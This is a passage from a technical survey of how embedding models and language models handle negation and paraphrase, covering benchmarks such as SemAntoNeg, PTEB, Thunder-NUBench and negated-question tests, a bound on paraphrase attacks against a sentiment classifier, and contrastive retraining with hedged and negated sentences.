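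Each test item has an original sentence, a paraphrase and an altered sentence from this process. An embedding model passes if it scores the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the altered sentence is. In one item, the original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", and the altered sentence changes "need" to "don't need". Counting "don't" as one word, the altered sentence's overlap with the original is 10/11, or 0.91, and the paraphrase's is 4/15, or 0.27.

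The researchers tested 29 embedding models. The table shows how often an altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

| Edit to the graph | How often it fooled the models (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | 31.0 |
| Negate one part of the sentence | 29.2 |
| Exchange two parts, such as biter and bitten | 20.8 |
| Delete a detail | 10.3 |
| Use a more general word, such as "animal" for "snake" | 8.7 |

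The two edits that reverse a claim were the most misleading. The low rate for more general words is probably due in part to the filter. These replacements rarely create a clear contradiction, so the few sentences that passed the fourth step probably changed the meaning more than usual. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the rate is low because the change is subtle, but a subtle change should be harder to detect. The categories also overlap slightly. In one case, deleting a detail removed the "not" from "The reason for the crash is not known", which effectively negates the sentence.

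Two people checked a sample of 200 altered sentences and agreed that nearly all differed in meaning from the originals. They found about 34% to 45% of them less fluent, so a model might sometimes have scored an altered sentence lower because it was awkward rather than because its meaning had changed.

Results also depended on which of two sets of paraphrases the test used. Paraphrases from PAWS share about 90% of their words with the original, while those from ChatGPT share about 40%. The table gives the percentage of items that selected models passed.

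| Model | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 96 | 82 |
| ember-v1 | 96 | 76 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91 | 70 |
| bge-base | 95 | 70 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 93 | 56 |
| LaBSE | 97 | 55 |
| SGPT-125M | 77 | 39 |

On the ChatGPT set, sentence-t5-large did best on every kind of edit, and all-mpnet-base-v2 was the most consistent across them. A few models passed 40% or fewer of the polarity items, which is worse than guessing. LaBSE had the best score on the PAWS paraphrases but scored near chance on the others, so a model's success with one set is weak evidence of how it will do when the paraphrase uses different words.

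Models from the BGE family passed about 95% of items when paraphrases kept 90% of the words, and 70% when they kept 40%. They passed only 6% in the study by Blair and colleagues, where GPT-4o rewrote opinions and kept almost none of the words. The BGE models differ in size and the texts differ in topic, so this is not a controlled comparison, but such a steep drop helps to explain why studies of similar models reach such different conclusions about negation.

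As Cao's criticism of MTEB would suggest, a high rank there did not guarantee success on this test. Among the 29 models, cde-small-v1 ranked first on MTEB but nineteenth here, while sentence-t5-large ranked sixteenth on MTEB and first here. When the researchers replaced the contradictions with altered sentences that the filter rated as probably neutral, the order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.91), although sentence-t5-large fell from 82% to 73%.

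### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Models can also fail to recognize paraphrases that share few words. To test for this, *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) sought paraphrases with as little shared wording as possible, whereas PAWS looked for non-paraphrases with as much as possible. PTEB, the benchmark from Frank and Afli, applies the idea to embedding models. A language model rewrites the test sentences each time the benchmark runs, so a developer cannot have trained on the exact wording.

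They compared three language models as rewriters and chose Gemma 3, partly because it changed the most words. They measured this by edit distance, roughly the share of words that must change to turn one text into the other. Gemma 3 averaged 0.81, compared with 0.63 for Qwen3 and 0.55 for gpt-oss.

Averaged over the embedding models, scores fell on 18 of the 20 datasets. The two exceptions were a set of English texts averaging 461 words and a Russian question-answering set. On the English tasks, scores fell most for classifying banking queries, by 5.8 points, and by only 1.3 points for document search. Frank and Afli suspect that classification depends on particular keywords, which rewording removes. They also observed that rewording short sentences relies heavily on synonyms, so each replaced word matters more than in a long text.

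The table compares the three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding by their rank correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Parameters | Original wording | Reworded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.4 | 77.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 billion | 84.3 | 78.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 billion | 84.9 | 79.9 | 5.0 |

The smallest model, EmbeddingGemma (300 million parameters), lost the least after rewording, only 1.7 points. But it also had the lowest score before rewording, so the small drop may not mean it is robust. The largest model still scored highest after rewording.

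How much the rewriter changes the text seems to matter. In a small comparison on one benchmark, scores for four of five embedding models fell most when Gemma 3 did the rewriting. This fits the view that scores follow wording, but a heavier rewrite is also more likely to change the meaning by accident.

PTEB measures the effect of typical rewordings, not ones chosen to defeat a particular model. The modest drops in score on PTEB therefore do not rule out much larger drops when someone tries many rewordings and keeps the one that lowers the score most.

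### The gap between harmless and harmful edits

Both failures come together in a criterion from Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a framework for attaching machine-checked guarantees to software built around language models. For a text x, one first lists some edits that keep the meaning and some that change it. With E(x) as the embedding, scaled to length 1, the criterion uses three quantities:

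radius = the largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over the edits x′ that keep the meaning

floor = the smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over the edits x′ that change the meaning

gap = floor − radius

A good encoder needs both a small radius and a large floor. A useless encoder that gave every text the same vector would have a radius of zero, but its floor would also be zero. A positive gap means that every harmful edit on the list moves the vector farther than every harmless one.

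For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. The invented cosines for "The valve must stay closed during the test" therefore give four distances:

| Rewrite | Meaning | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve must remain closed during the test | Same | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Keep the valve shut until testing ends | Same | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The valve must stay open during the test | Opposite | 0.90 | 0.20 |
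| Leave the valve open until testing ends | Opposite | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The radius is 0.50, the floor is 0.20 and the gap is −0.30. The reversals are farther away than the faithful rewrites on average (0.40 against 0.30), and the AUROC is 0.75 because three of the four pairings are in the right order. Unlike the averages and the AUROC, the gap shows that no cut-off can accept both faithful rewrites and reject both reversals, because it depends only on the farthest faithful rewrite and the nearest reversal.

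The gap also depends on which edits are listed. Without "Keep the valve shut until testing ends", the radius is 0.10 and the gap rises to +0.10. Adding a faithful rewrite never lowers the radius, and adding a reversal never raises the floor, so a longer list never widens the gap. A positive gap therefore applies only to the listed edits. Even if every sentence has a positive gap, a single cut-off may not work for all of them, because one sentence's floor may lie below another's radius.

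Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-5 wrote 25 faithful rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three other language models checked them. The gap was positive for only 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 20% with all-mpnet-base-v2. The OpenAI model's figures were much better for some combinations when the results were broken down by type of edit.

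| Faithful rewording | Change of meaning | Questions with a positive gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | A different person, place or thing | 96.7 |
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | Negation | 86.5 |
| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6 |
| Free paraphrase | A different person, place or thing | 84.7 |
| Free paraphrase | One attribute, such as a date | 45.0 |

Each row uses only some of the edits, so part of the improvement over 30% comes from shorter lists. The differences between rows are more informative. With all kinds of rewording pooled, the gap was positive in 79% of cases when the edit named a different entity, 60% when it was a negation and 38% when it changed one attribute. The model therefore handled negation better than a changed date or number, as in Frias's audit of the deployed drift guard. Koomullil ran this breakdown after the main test had failed, so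 it is more a source of hypotheses than a confirmed result.

The outcome reversed on paragraphs of about 110 tokens, where the gap was positive for all 64 paragraphs with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the other. A smaller radius for long text is plausible, since the longest texts in PTEB also lost little from rewording. The large floor is harder to explain. The median gap was 0.39 for the OpenAI model, so in at least half the paragraphs even the closest meaning-changing edit had a squared distance of 0.39 or more, or a cosine of about 0.80 or less. Inserting one "not" usually has a much smaller effect, especially in a long text. The edits therefore probably changed more than a word or a single fact, so the result does not show that embeddings reliably detect one negation in a paragraph.

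The radius also limits how much a faithful rewording can disturb a search. If d is the vector of a document, also of length 1, then

|E(x)·d − E(x′)·d| ≤ √radius

for every faithful edit x′ on the list. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how far the product of two vectors can change when one of them moves. In the valve example the limit is √0.50, or about 0.71, which is too wide to be useful. The experiment had the same problem. Rewording a short question changed the set of ten best search results more than 80% of the time, and the bound was poor at predicting when this would happen. A guarantee can be mathematically correct and still say little about whether a search will return the same documents.

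### When two models disagree about a rewording

Some attackers need to fool one model without being flagged by another. Earlier work in finance had found paraphrases that stayed close to the original under a reference embedding model but changed whether a classifier labelled the text positive, negative or neutral. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how far such a paraphrase can shift the classifier's output.

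They call the model under attack the target and the model that judges closeness the proxy. Text changes in discrete steps, so they approximate small rewordings by a continuous vector u, whose coordinates say how much of each kind of change to apply. Two matrices then describe how far each model's vector moves:

squared movement in the target ≈ uᵀAu

squared movement in the proxy ≈ uᵀBu

The attacker wants the largest target movement for a given proxy movement. The best achievable ratio is

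λ* = the largest value of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

which is the largest solution λ of Au = λBu. The search for invariant directions by Dasgupta and colleagues used the same kind of equation, with changes of meaning in place of A and paraphrases in place of B.

Suppose an attacker can reword a sentence in two ways. Changing the word order moves the target's vector three times as far as the proxy's, and replacing words with synonyms moves both equally far. If the two kinds of change move each vector in perpendicular directions, the squared ratios are 9 and 1, and λ* is the larger, 9. An attacker who may move the proxy's vector by at most 0.05 can move the target's by up to √9 × 0.05 = 0.15.

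A large movement does not always change the classifier's answer. Suppose the target's vector lies 0.10 from the boundary between two labels. A movement of 0.15 straight toward the boundary would cross it. If changes of word order move the vector parallel to the boundary, however, only the synonyms help, and they move it by 0.05. In general, the attacker can change the answer if

η √Σ > γ

where η is the permitted proxy distance and γ is the distance to the boundary. Σ is like λ*, but it counts only movement toward or away from the boundary, so it can never be larger than λ*. Dividing γ by √Σ gives the smallest proxy distance at which the answer should change, which serves as a score for how robust each sentence is.

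The researchers tested this on 190 financial sentences that FinBERT, a sentiment classifier, had labelled correctly, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the proxy. They estimated the matrices from small mathematical changes to the input tokens and, separately, from sets of generated paraphrases. The typical λ* was about 110 times as large as Σ by the first method and 30 times by the second. Most of the movement that the proxy does not capture therefore runs in directions that hardly affect FinBERT's label. A duplicate filter compares whole vectors, so that movement would change its similarity scores even where the classifier's label stayed the same.

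When paraphrases had to stay within the median proxy distance, the robustness score separated sentences with a successful paraphrase from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91. Its rank correlation with the smallest proxy distance that actually changed the label was 0.58. But the researchers computed the score from the same paraphrases whose success it predicted, so it may predict less well on new ones. The score also overstated the risk, since the theory put about 97% of sentences at risk at the largest distances tested, while a search through all the paraphrases found a successful one for about 39%. Some of this difference comes from the approximation and some from the small number of candidates, about 35 for a typical sentence. Each success proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that sentence, but untested paraphrases might also work on the sentences where the search failed.

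The proxy used to judge whether paraphrases preserve meaning, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an embedding model that failed almost every item of SemAntoNeg. It might therefore accept "Profits fell" as a close paraphrase of "Profits did not fall", and FinBERT would be right to change its label. Such cases may be rare, because the paraphrase generator is meant to preserve meaning, but a small proxy distance cannot rule them out. Human judgements of the successful paraphrases would show how many revealed real errors by the classifier.

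## Whether models that answer in words handle negation better

A model that answers in words can read a sentence and its negation together, which worked better in Deng's comparison than encoding them as separate vectors. It can also follow an instruction about how the two differ.

Early results were poor. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which reviews that work, the models often ignored negation, did not capture what negative words mean, and could not reason from negated statements. Larger models did no better and sometimes did worse, and only training to follow instructions helped. Later studies have overturned the finding about size, but some of the failures remain.

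### Choosing the exact denial of a sentence

So and colleagues designed Thunder-NUBench to test whether a model knows how much of a sentence a negation covers. Each of its 1,261 test items gives a sentence, usually from Wikipedia, and four options. The model has to pick the standard negation, which reverses the truth of the main claim. In an invented example, the original sentence is "The bridge, which opened in May, has two lanes".

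| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | The bridge, which opened in May, does not have two lanes |
| Local negation | The bridge, which did not open in May, has two lanes |
| Contradiction | The bridge, which opened in May, has four lanes |
| Paraphrase | The bridge is a two-lane crossing that opened in May |

So and colleagues wrote the standard and local negations by hand because language models often negated only part of a sentence when asked to negate the whole. GPT-4o drafted the contradictions and paraphrases, and the researchers revised them. The contradictions contain no negative words, so a model could score about 50% by discarding every option without a "not" and guessing between the other two. That makes 50% a better baseline than the 25% for blind guessing.

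The models answered with a single letter and saw no worked examples. One version of the prompt gave a short definition of standard negation, and the other spelled out a procedure for producing it.

| Model | Short definition (%) | Detailed procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.8 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7 | 90.2 |
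| GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6 | 91.5 |

The best models score far above 50%, so they must take account of where the "not" falls. The Llama model does not clearly beat the baseline. The detailed procedure, which includes rules such as "the negation of 'A and B' is 'not A or not B'", also raised the commercial models' scores a great deal, by more than 14 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Some errors under the short definition may therefore come from uncertainty about which operation the benchmark requires. A high score under the detailed procedure shows that a model can apply a negation rule it has been given, which is easier than applying one unprompted.

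People also found the test difficult. Eleven fluent English speakers answered 50 of the items using the detailed procedure and averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. GPT-4.1 scored higher than their average, but on the full set of items. Part of the difficulty lies in the conventions, which a careful reader could reasonably dispute. The guidelines treat "but" like "and", so denying either half is enough, but in a sentence with "while", only the main clause is negated.

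With the detailed procedure, the Llama model's most common mistake was choosing the local negation, which it did in about 35% of all items. It chose the contradiction and the paraphrase in about 7% each. It rarely mistook a paraphrase for a negation, whereas many embedding models place a negation closer to the original sentence than they place a paraphrase. It went wrong most often on sentences that join two claims, where it chose the local negation 56% of the time. Denying only one of the claims, as in "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", does make the original false, so it would be too harsh to count this choice as a failure to understand "not".

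How a sentence expresses negation also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compared the same negation expressed with a prefix and with the word "not", and accuracy differed greatly between the two.

### Questions whose answer should change

When a model gives a wrong answer to a negated question, it may have missed the negation or it may not know the subject. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, separated the two by asking every question in both forms. They gave the model a passage about Jimi Hendrix, for example, and asked "Who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967?" They then asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar there. A model that answers "Jimi Hendrix" both times has found the fact and missed the negation. They call this negation blindness and measure it as

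BLD = (questions answered correctly in the affirmative form and given the same answer in the negated form) / (all questions)

The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting web pages, and appeared in four formats: yes or no, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank, and free response. The table shows two of these formats.

| Model | Affirmative, multiple choice (% correct) | Negated, multiple choice (% correct) | BLD, multiple choice | BLD, free response |
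|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.7 | 63.2 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 31.2 | 67.7 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.9 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 26.1 |

The multiple-choice results are worse than they look. Three of the four options are people who did not set fire to a guitar, so guessing would be right 75% of the time on the negated questions. All four models scored below that, which means they chose the one wrong option more often than chance. That option is the name that the passage connects with the event.

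BLD can favor models that know fewer answers, because its denominator is all questions and those models have fewer chances to repeat an answer. Dividing by the affirmative accuracy corrects for this. In the free-response format, BLD fell from 47.5 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 38.2 for the 72-billion version. As a share of the questions that each model answered correctly, the improvement was larger, from about 57% to 42%. BLD also counts any new answer as a success, even a false or irrelevant one.

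Models repeated famous answers more often. The researchers ranked answers by Wikipedia page views, and BLD rose most clearly in the top quarter. For Llama 3.1, BLD differed by about 31 points between the least and most popular quarters. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that models repeat an answer more often when they are confident in it.

Yoon and colleagues also provide the most recent figures, for two commercial models from 2026. Their benchmark contains about 105,000 pairs of questions on facts, logic and pictures. Unlike BLD, their measure counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 71% and Gemma 3 27B in 37%. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same. This is unlikely to have distorted the results much, because its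 judgements matched the majority of human annotators in about 96% of decisions.

Fame cannot be the only cause. Two of the benchmark's six sources use invented people, so a model cannot have learned the answers from its training text. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer in 61% of the cases from one of these sources and 68% from the other, more often than on ordinary facts.

A more charitable explanation is that the models guess at what the user meant. Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a system trained to be helpful might treat the "not" as a slip. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical or ambiguous questions but deliberately kept those that were only unusual. Asking the models to restate each question before answering would test this explanation, since a model that had noticed the "not" but treated it as a slip could say so. This explanation accounts for less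 of the multiple-choice results, because a negated question about four names is reasonable to ask.

The scores on Thunder-NUBench are compatible with the repeated answers in the question tests because the tasks differ. In Thunder-NUBench, the prompt is about negation and contains every sentence that the model needs. In the question tests, "not" is one small word in a request about something else, and the model has to avoid repeating the original answer. Models seem to be much better at identifying a negation than at applying one while doing another task.

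### Model size and language

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, re-examined the 2023 finding that larger models handle negation no better. They used textual entailment, a simpler form of natural language inference in which a model decides only whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Each premise came with two hypotheses, one true and one false, that differed only in whether the verb was negated. For example, one premise said that a film called *Quay* opened in New York, and its hypotheses were that the film premiered in Los Angeles and that it did not.

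In this design, a model that ignored "not" would give both hypotheses the same verdict and get exactly one right, for an accuracy of 50%. All nine models scored higher, so they used the negation at least some of the time. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families and ranged from 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. They had to reply "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning.

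The researchers compared each model's accuracy on the two kinds of hypothesis, since a model that handles negation well should do equally well on both. The gap was generally smaller in larger models, and averaged over languages, size had a rank correlation of 0.867 with the relative change in accuracy. Exceptions included a marked drop in accuracy for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on one dataset. The sample was small, with nine models from three families, and the larger models may also have been better trained.

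The result nevertheless agrees with the other studies. Accuracy on Thunder-NUBench was 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 76% for the largest. In the multiple-choice test by Kim and colleagues, BLD was 37 points lower for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion version. In Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters changed their answers in 39%, 47% and 63% of cases. Four tests therefore contradict the earlier claim that size makes no difference. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that their choice of models, the amount of fine-tuning or a general improvement in model quality could explain the change. Their models had all been trained to follow instructions, the only thing that had helped in 2023.

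The evidence about differences between languages is weaker. The researchers used DeepL to translate their English items into Czech, German and Ukrainian, and found no systematic errors in the 600 rows of each translated dataset that they checked by hand. In Czech and Ukrainian, unlike standard English, several negative words in a sentence can together express a single negation, so a model that counted them separately could get the meaning backwards. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between languages, although accuracy was higher in English than in Czech and German, and they call the results language-dependent in their abstract.

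The kind of premise mattered more. Half of the datasets use factual passages from Wikipedia, which average 54 words in English, and the others use image captions, which average 14. The correlation with size was strong for the passages and only weak to moderate for the captions. Captions leave out much of the detail needed to tell whether a hypothesis describes the same scene, so some of a model's errors will have nothing to do with negation.

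### Step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them account for a "not" they would otherwise miss. Kim and colleagues tested this by prompting their four models to reason step by step. The table shows BLD averaged over the four question formats.

| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8 | 34.8 |
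| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.8 | 29.0 |

BLD fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and format, rising only for GPT-3.5 Turbo on yes-or-no questions, from 30.9 to 35.4. Kim and colleagues attribute such cases to mistakes in early steps that carry through to the answer. Asking the models to break a question into parts was less reliable, and it worsened GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in three of the four formats.

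Training a model to reason had a larger effect. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning. On free-response questions, its BLD fell from 46.9 to 17.4, while its accuracy on the affirmative questions fell only from 88.8% to 86.0%. Among questions the model could answer, the share with a repeated answer therefore fell from about 53% to 20%. They also report that results from OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, support the same conclusion. But the Qwen comparison does not separate the effect of the written steps from other effects of the extra training, and it covers only one question format.

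Discussion between models also helped. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama and Claude debated each question before a moderator gave the final answer, average BLD was 24.5. A majority vote of the same three models scored 46.5, worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude alone. A vote can't correct an error that most of the models make, and these models probably tended to repeat the same well-known name.

All the models in these reasoning experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Running Yoon and colleagues' benchmark on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 with long and short reasoning would show whether newer models gain as much from longer reasoning.

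### What an answer reveals about the representation

A correct answer is evidence about the model's whole computation, and a sentence vector is only one product of that computation. In the entailment test, the model reads both sentences together, unlike a duplicate filter or drift guard. The same network could therefore judge entailment well and still produce nearly identical vectors for a sentence and its negation.

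A model can also answer negated questions correctly by giving a stock reply. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the desired answers. On the kind of question used in training, it then changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58%. But within each category of question, such as those that ask for a city, a single answer made up about 92% of its replies on average. The model had mostly learned a stock reply, though you could not tell this from the 97% rate alone. Across all question types, when the stock reply was itself the answer to avoid, the model changed its answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before training.

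Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because the models Zhou and colleagues tested usually registered a negation even when they answered wrongly.

Thunder-NUBench shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how researchers obtain its answer. Besides asking models to choose a letter, So and colleagues compared the probabilities that each open model gave to the full text of the four options as continuations of the prompt. With the detailed procedure, Qwen3-32B scored 76.1% when it chose a letter and 51.4% when the researchers used the probabilities. The probability of a long sentence depends on how natural its wording is as well as on whether it is the right answer, much as a cosine score reflects both wording and meaning.

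Gains from written reasoning are the weakest evidence about the sentence vectors. In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, the question's hidden states are fixed before the model writes its first step. Prompting for more steps can improve the answer by adding text that the model uses later, such as a reminder that the question is about who did *not* do something. That text would not change a similarity score computed from the question's hidden states.

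## Whether training can make similarity respect negation

If a sentence's vector already encodes negation but the similarity score gives it too little weight, a modest change should fix the score. Developers can retrain the model on examples of negation, or they can change only how they compare its vectors. Researchers have tried both, with clear gains on tests of negation but losses elsewhere.

A gain on one set of sentences may not carry over to another. The overlap-adjusted rule that Frias fitted, for instance, fell to about chance on separately written sentences. Frias argues that anyone who proposes a repair should test it on sentences by a different author. Testing it on a different form of negation is equally important.

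### One triple and its loss

Contrastive training can use triples, each consisting of an original sentence (the anchor), a sentence the model should place close to it, and one it should place farther away. In one triple from *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, the anchor is "I will go to school", the close sentence is the hedged "I will probably go to school", and the distant sentence is "I will not go to school". Hedging weakens a claim without reversing it, so the researchers assume that the hedged sentence is closer in meaning to the anchor than the denial.

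With a single non-match, the loss from the first section simplifies to

loss = log ( 1 + e^((s⁻ − s⁺)/τ) )

where s⁺ is the anchor's cosine with the hedged version and s⁻ is its cosine with the denial. Suppose τ is 0.05, the hedged version scores 0.90 and the denial scores 0.95. The exponent is 1 and the loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. If training lowers the denial's score to 0.80, the exponent is −2 and the loss is about 0.13.

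The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 0.05 to both would leave it unchanged. Training therefore teaches the model which score should be higher but not what either value should be, so a developer who retrains a model has to choose a new cut-off.

This loss usually takes its non-matches at random from other training pairs, which are nearly always about something else, so a model can satisfy it by recognising topics. Using the anchor's denial as the non-match prevents this, because the two sentences have the same topic.

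### Training on hedged and negated sentences

The researchers began with 50,000 anchors from five collections, including image captions and simplified Wikipedia articles. For each anchor, GPT-3.5 wrote two hedged versions and four denials, one for each kind of negation. For "The bridge is safe", the denials might be "is not safe", "is never safe", "is unsafe" and "is dangerous". The researchers discarded outputs that differed from the anchor by roughly ten words or more, which left 31,000 anchors with all six outputs. Each triple combines an anchor, a denial and a hedged version, so there are eight triples per anchor and 248,000 in all.

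Hedged sentences make good matches partly because many contain negative words, so a model that pushed away every sentence with "not" would often be wrong. About two thirds of the multi-word hedges the researchers supplied to GPT-3.5 include "not" or a similar form, as in "not entirely clear". But the single-word list includes "impossible", "doubtful" and "cannot". A sentence built around one of these nearly denies the anchor, and training would still pull it closer to the anchor.

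Retraining all-mpnet-base-v2, a standard embedding model, on the triples produced HedgeMPNet. Before retraining, the model gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85.

The table compares the two models with NegMPNet, which other researchers trained from the same starting model on about 80,000 sentence pairs, most of which negate the main verb with "not".

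| Test | Chance | Original model | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search, negation in the documents) | 25 | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (search, queries that exclude something) | 50 | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT (agreement with similarity scores) | 0 | 34.9 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual (altered medical statements) | 0 | 16.2 | 51.3 | 47.3 |

In NevIR, two documents differ only in a negation, and each of two queries matches one of them. A model passes an item only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first both times and fail, which is why the original model scored far below chance. HedgeMPNet scored 40.6, a large improvement, but it still fails most items.

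NegMPNet leads on CANNOT, but it had an unfair advantage because its training data came from the same dataset. On ExcluIR it scored below chance, while the original model scored 69.3. The researchers conclude that the variety of negations matters more than the number of examples. This comparison supports them, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

The researchers tested this repair on NevIR, ExcluIR and CANNOT, which other research groups built, and found little text shared with their training data. M3-Counterfactual is a less independent test because two of the researchers helped build the dataset it comes from. ExcluIR also tested a new form of negation, with queries that ask for everything except some named thing, and the gain there was the smallest, at under four points. All of the tests were in English.

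Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that reads the query and both documents together, scored 74.0 on NevIR without such training when asked which document was more relevant. Training it on the same data raised the score to 78.1 but lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 67.1%.

### The conflict between topic and polarity

The training seems to have lowered the embedding model's general performance only slightly on average. Its score on the 56 English datasets of MTEB, the general benchmark, fell from 58.8 to 57.1, but scores on some individual datasets rose or fell by more.

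| Task group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Document search | 43.1 | 35.8 |

Document search lost about a sixth of its score. In a further experiment on a smaller set of tasks, a version trained with the generated denials but without the hedged sentences saw its search score fall from 48.5 to 30.9. Another version, trained with the hedged sentences and the source dataset's original non-matches instead of the new denials, held its search score at 48.8 but did no better than the untrained model on negation. The denials therefore seem to have caused both the gains and the losses.

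These results reflect a conflict between search, where a claim and its denial should both be near the question they answer, and duplicate checking, where they should be far from each other. Cao notes more generally that different tasks need different balances of topic and negation. Even in search, matching on topic alone is not always enough, as the ExcluIR queries show.

The conflict may be less severe than the search scores suggest. By the geometric limit described earlier, a claim and its denial can have a cosine of only 0.39, the score HedgeMPNet gave the "hoax" sentence, and both still have a cosine of 0.83 with the same question. Search would work well as long as texts on other subjects scored below 0.83. The fall in search scores may therefore come from the training examples rather than from geometry. Every generated denial is about the same subject as its anchor, so the new triples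 train the model to separate claims from denials but do little to keep it good at separating subjects.

### When training overcorrects

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, show how the choice of non-matches affects this balance. Their task is to find arguments for or against a claim, and each query joins an instruction, such as "Find arguments supporting", to the claim. An argument can be a non-match because it takes the wrong side or because it is about something else. The instruction partly avoids the conflict, because it lets one model produce different query vectors for different purposes while the document vectors stay the same.

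Untrained models mostly ignored instructions about which side of a claim to retrieve. On held-out data, 39.7% of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved took the wrong side. Sparacino and colleagues then trained it on triples in which every non-match addressed the right claim but took the wrong side, and the figure fell to 2%. But on a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share that took the requested side but concerned another claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, which they call "topical collapse".

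They traced the change by deleting one word of the query at a time and measuring how much the query's cosine similarity with a document moved. Words from the claim accounted for 75% of the total movement before training and 64% afterwards, so the instruction had gained influence relative to the claim. A weakness of this method is that deleting a word can also make the query ungrammatical.

To restore the balance, they split the non-matches equally among arguments with only the wrong side, only the wrong claim, and both wrong. The trade-off is clear in Instructor-XL, an older embedding model.

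| Training of Instructor-XL | Wrong side (%) | Right side, wrong claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Non-matches with the wrong side only | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| Equal mixture | 31.4 | 5.1 |

The mixture reduced the share of results about the wrong claim but brought back much of the wrong-side error. BGE-Large behaved similarly. Only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model regained some of its focus on topic while staying sensitive to stance. Training on wrong-side arguments had cut its wrong-side rate on this dataset from 33.5% to 3.9%, with 11.7% of its results about the wrong claim. The mixture lowered that share to 9.8%.

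A further change lowered it to 7.8%. The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite half of the wrong-side arguments to share many words with the right ones. They avoided plain negation because denying a true fact produces a false statement, and a model might learn to detect falsehood instead of stance. The rewritten arguments accept the facts but deny that they support the claim. Their average lexical overlap with the originals was 0.59, compared with 0.09 for ordinary pairs of opposing arguments. With this change, 84.5% of the arguments Qwen retrieved were correct, its best result on this dataset.

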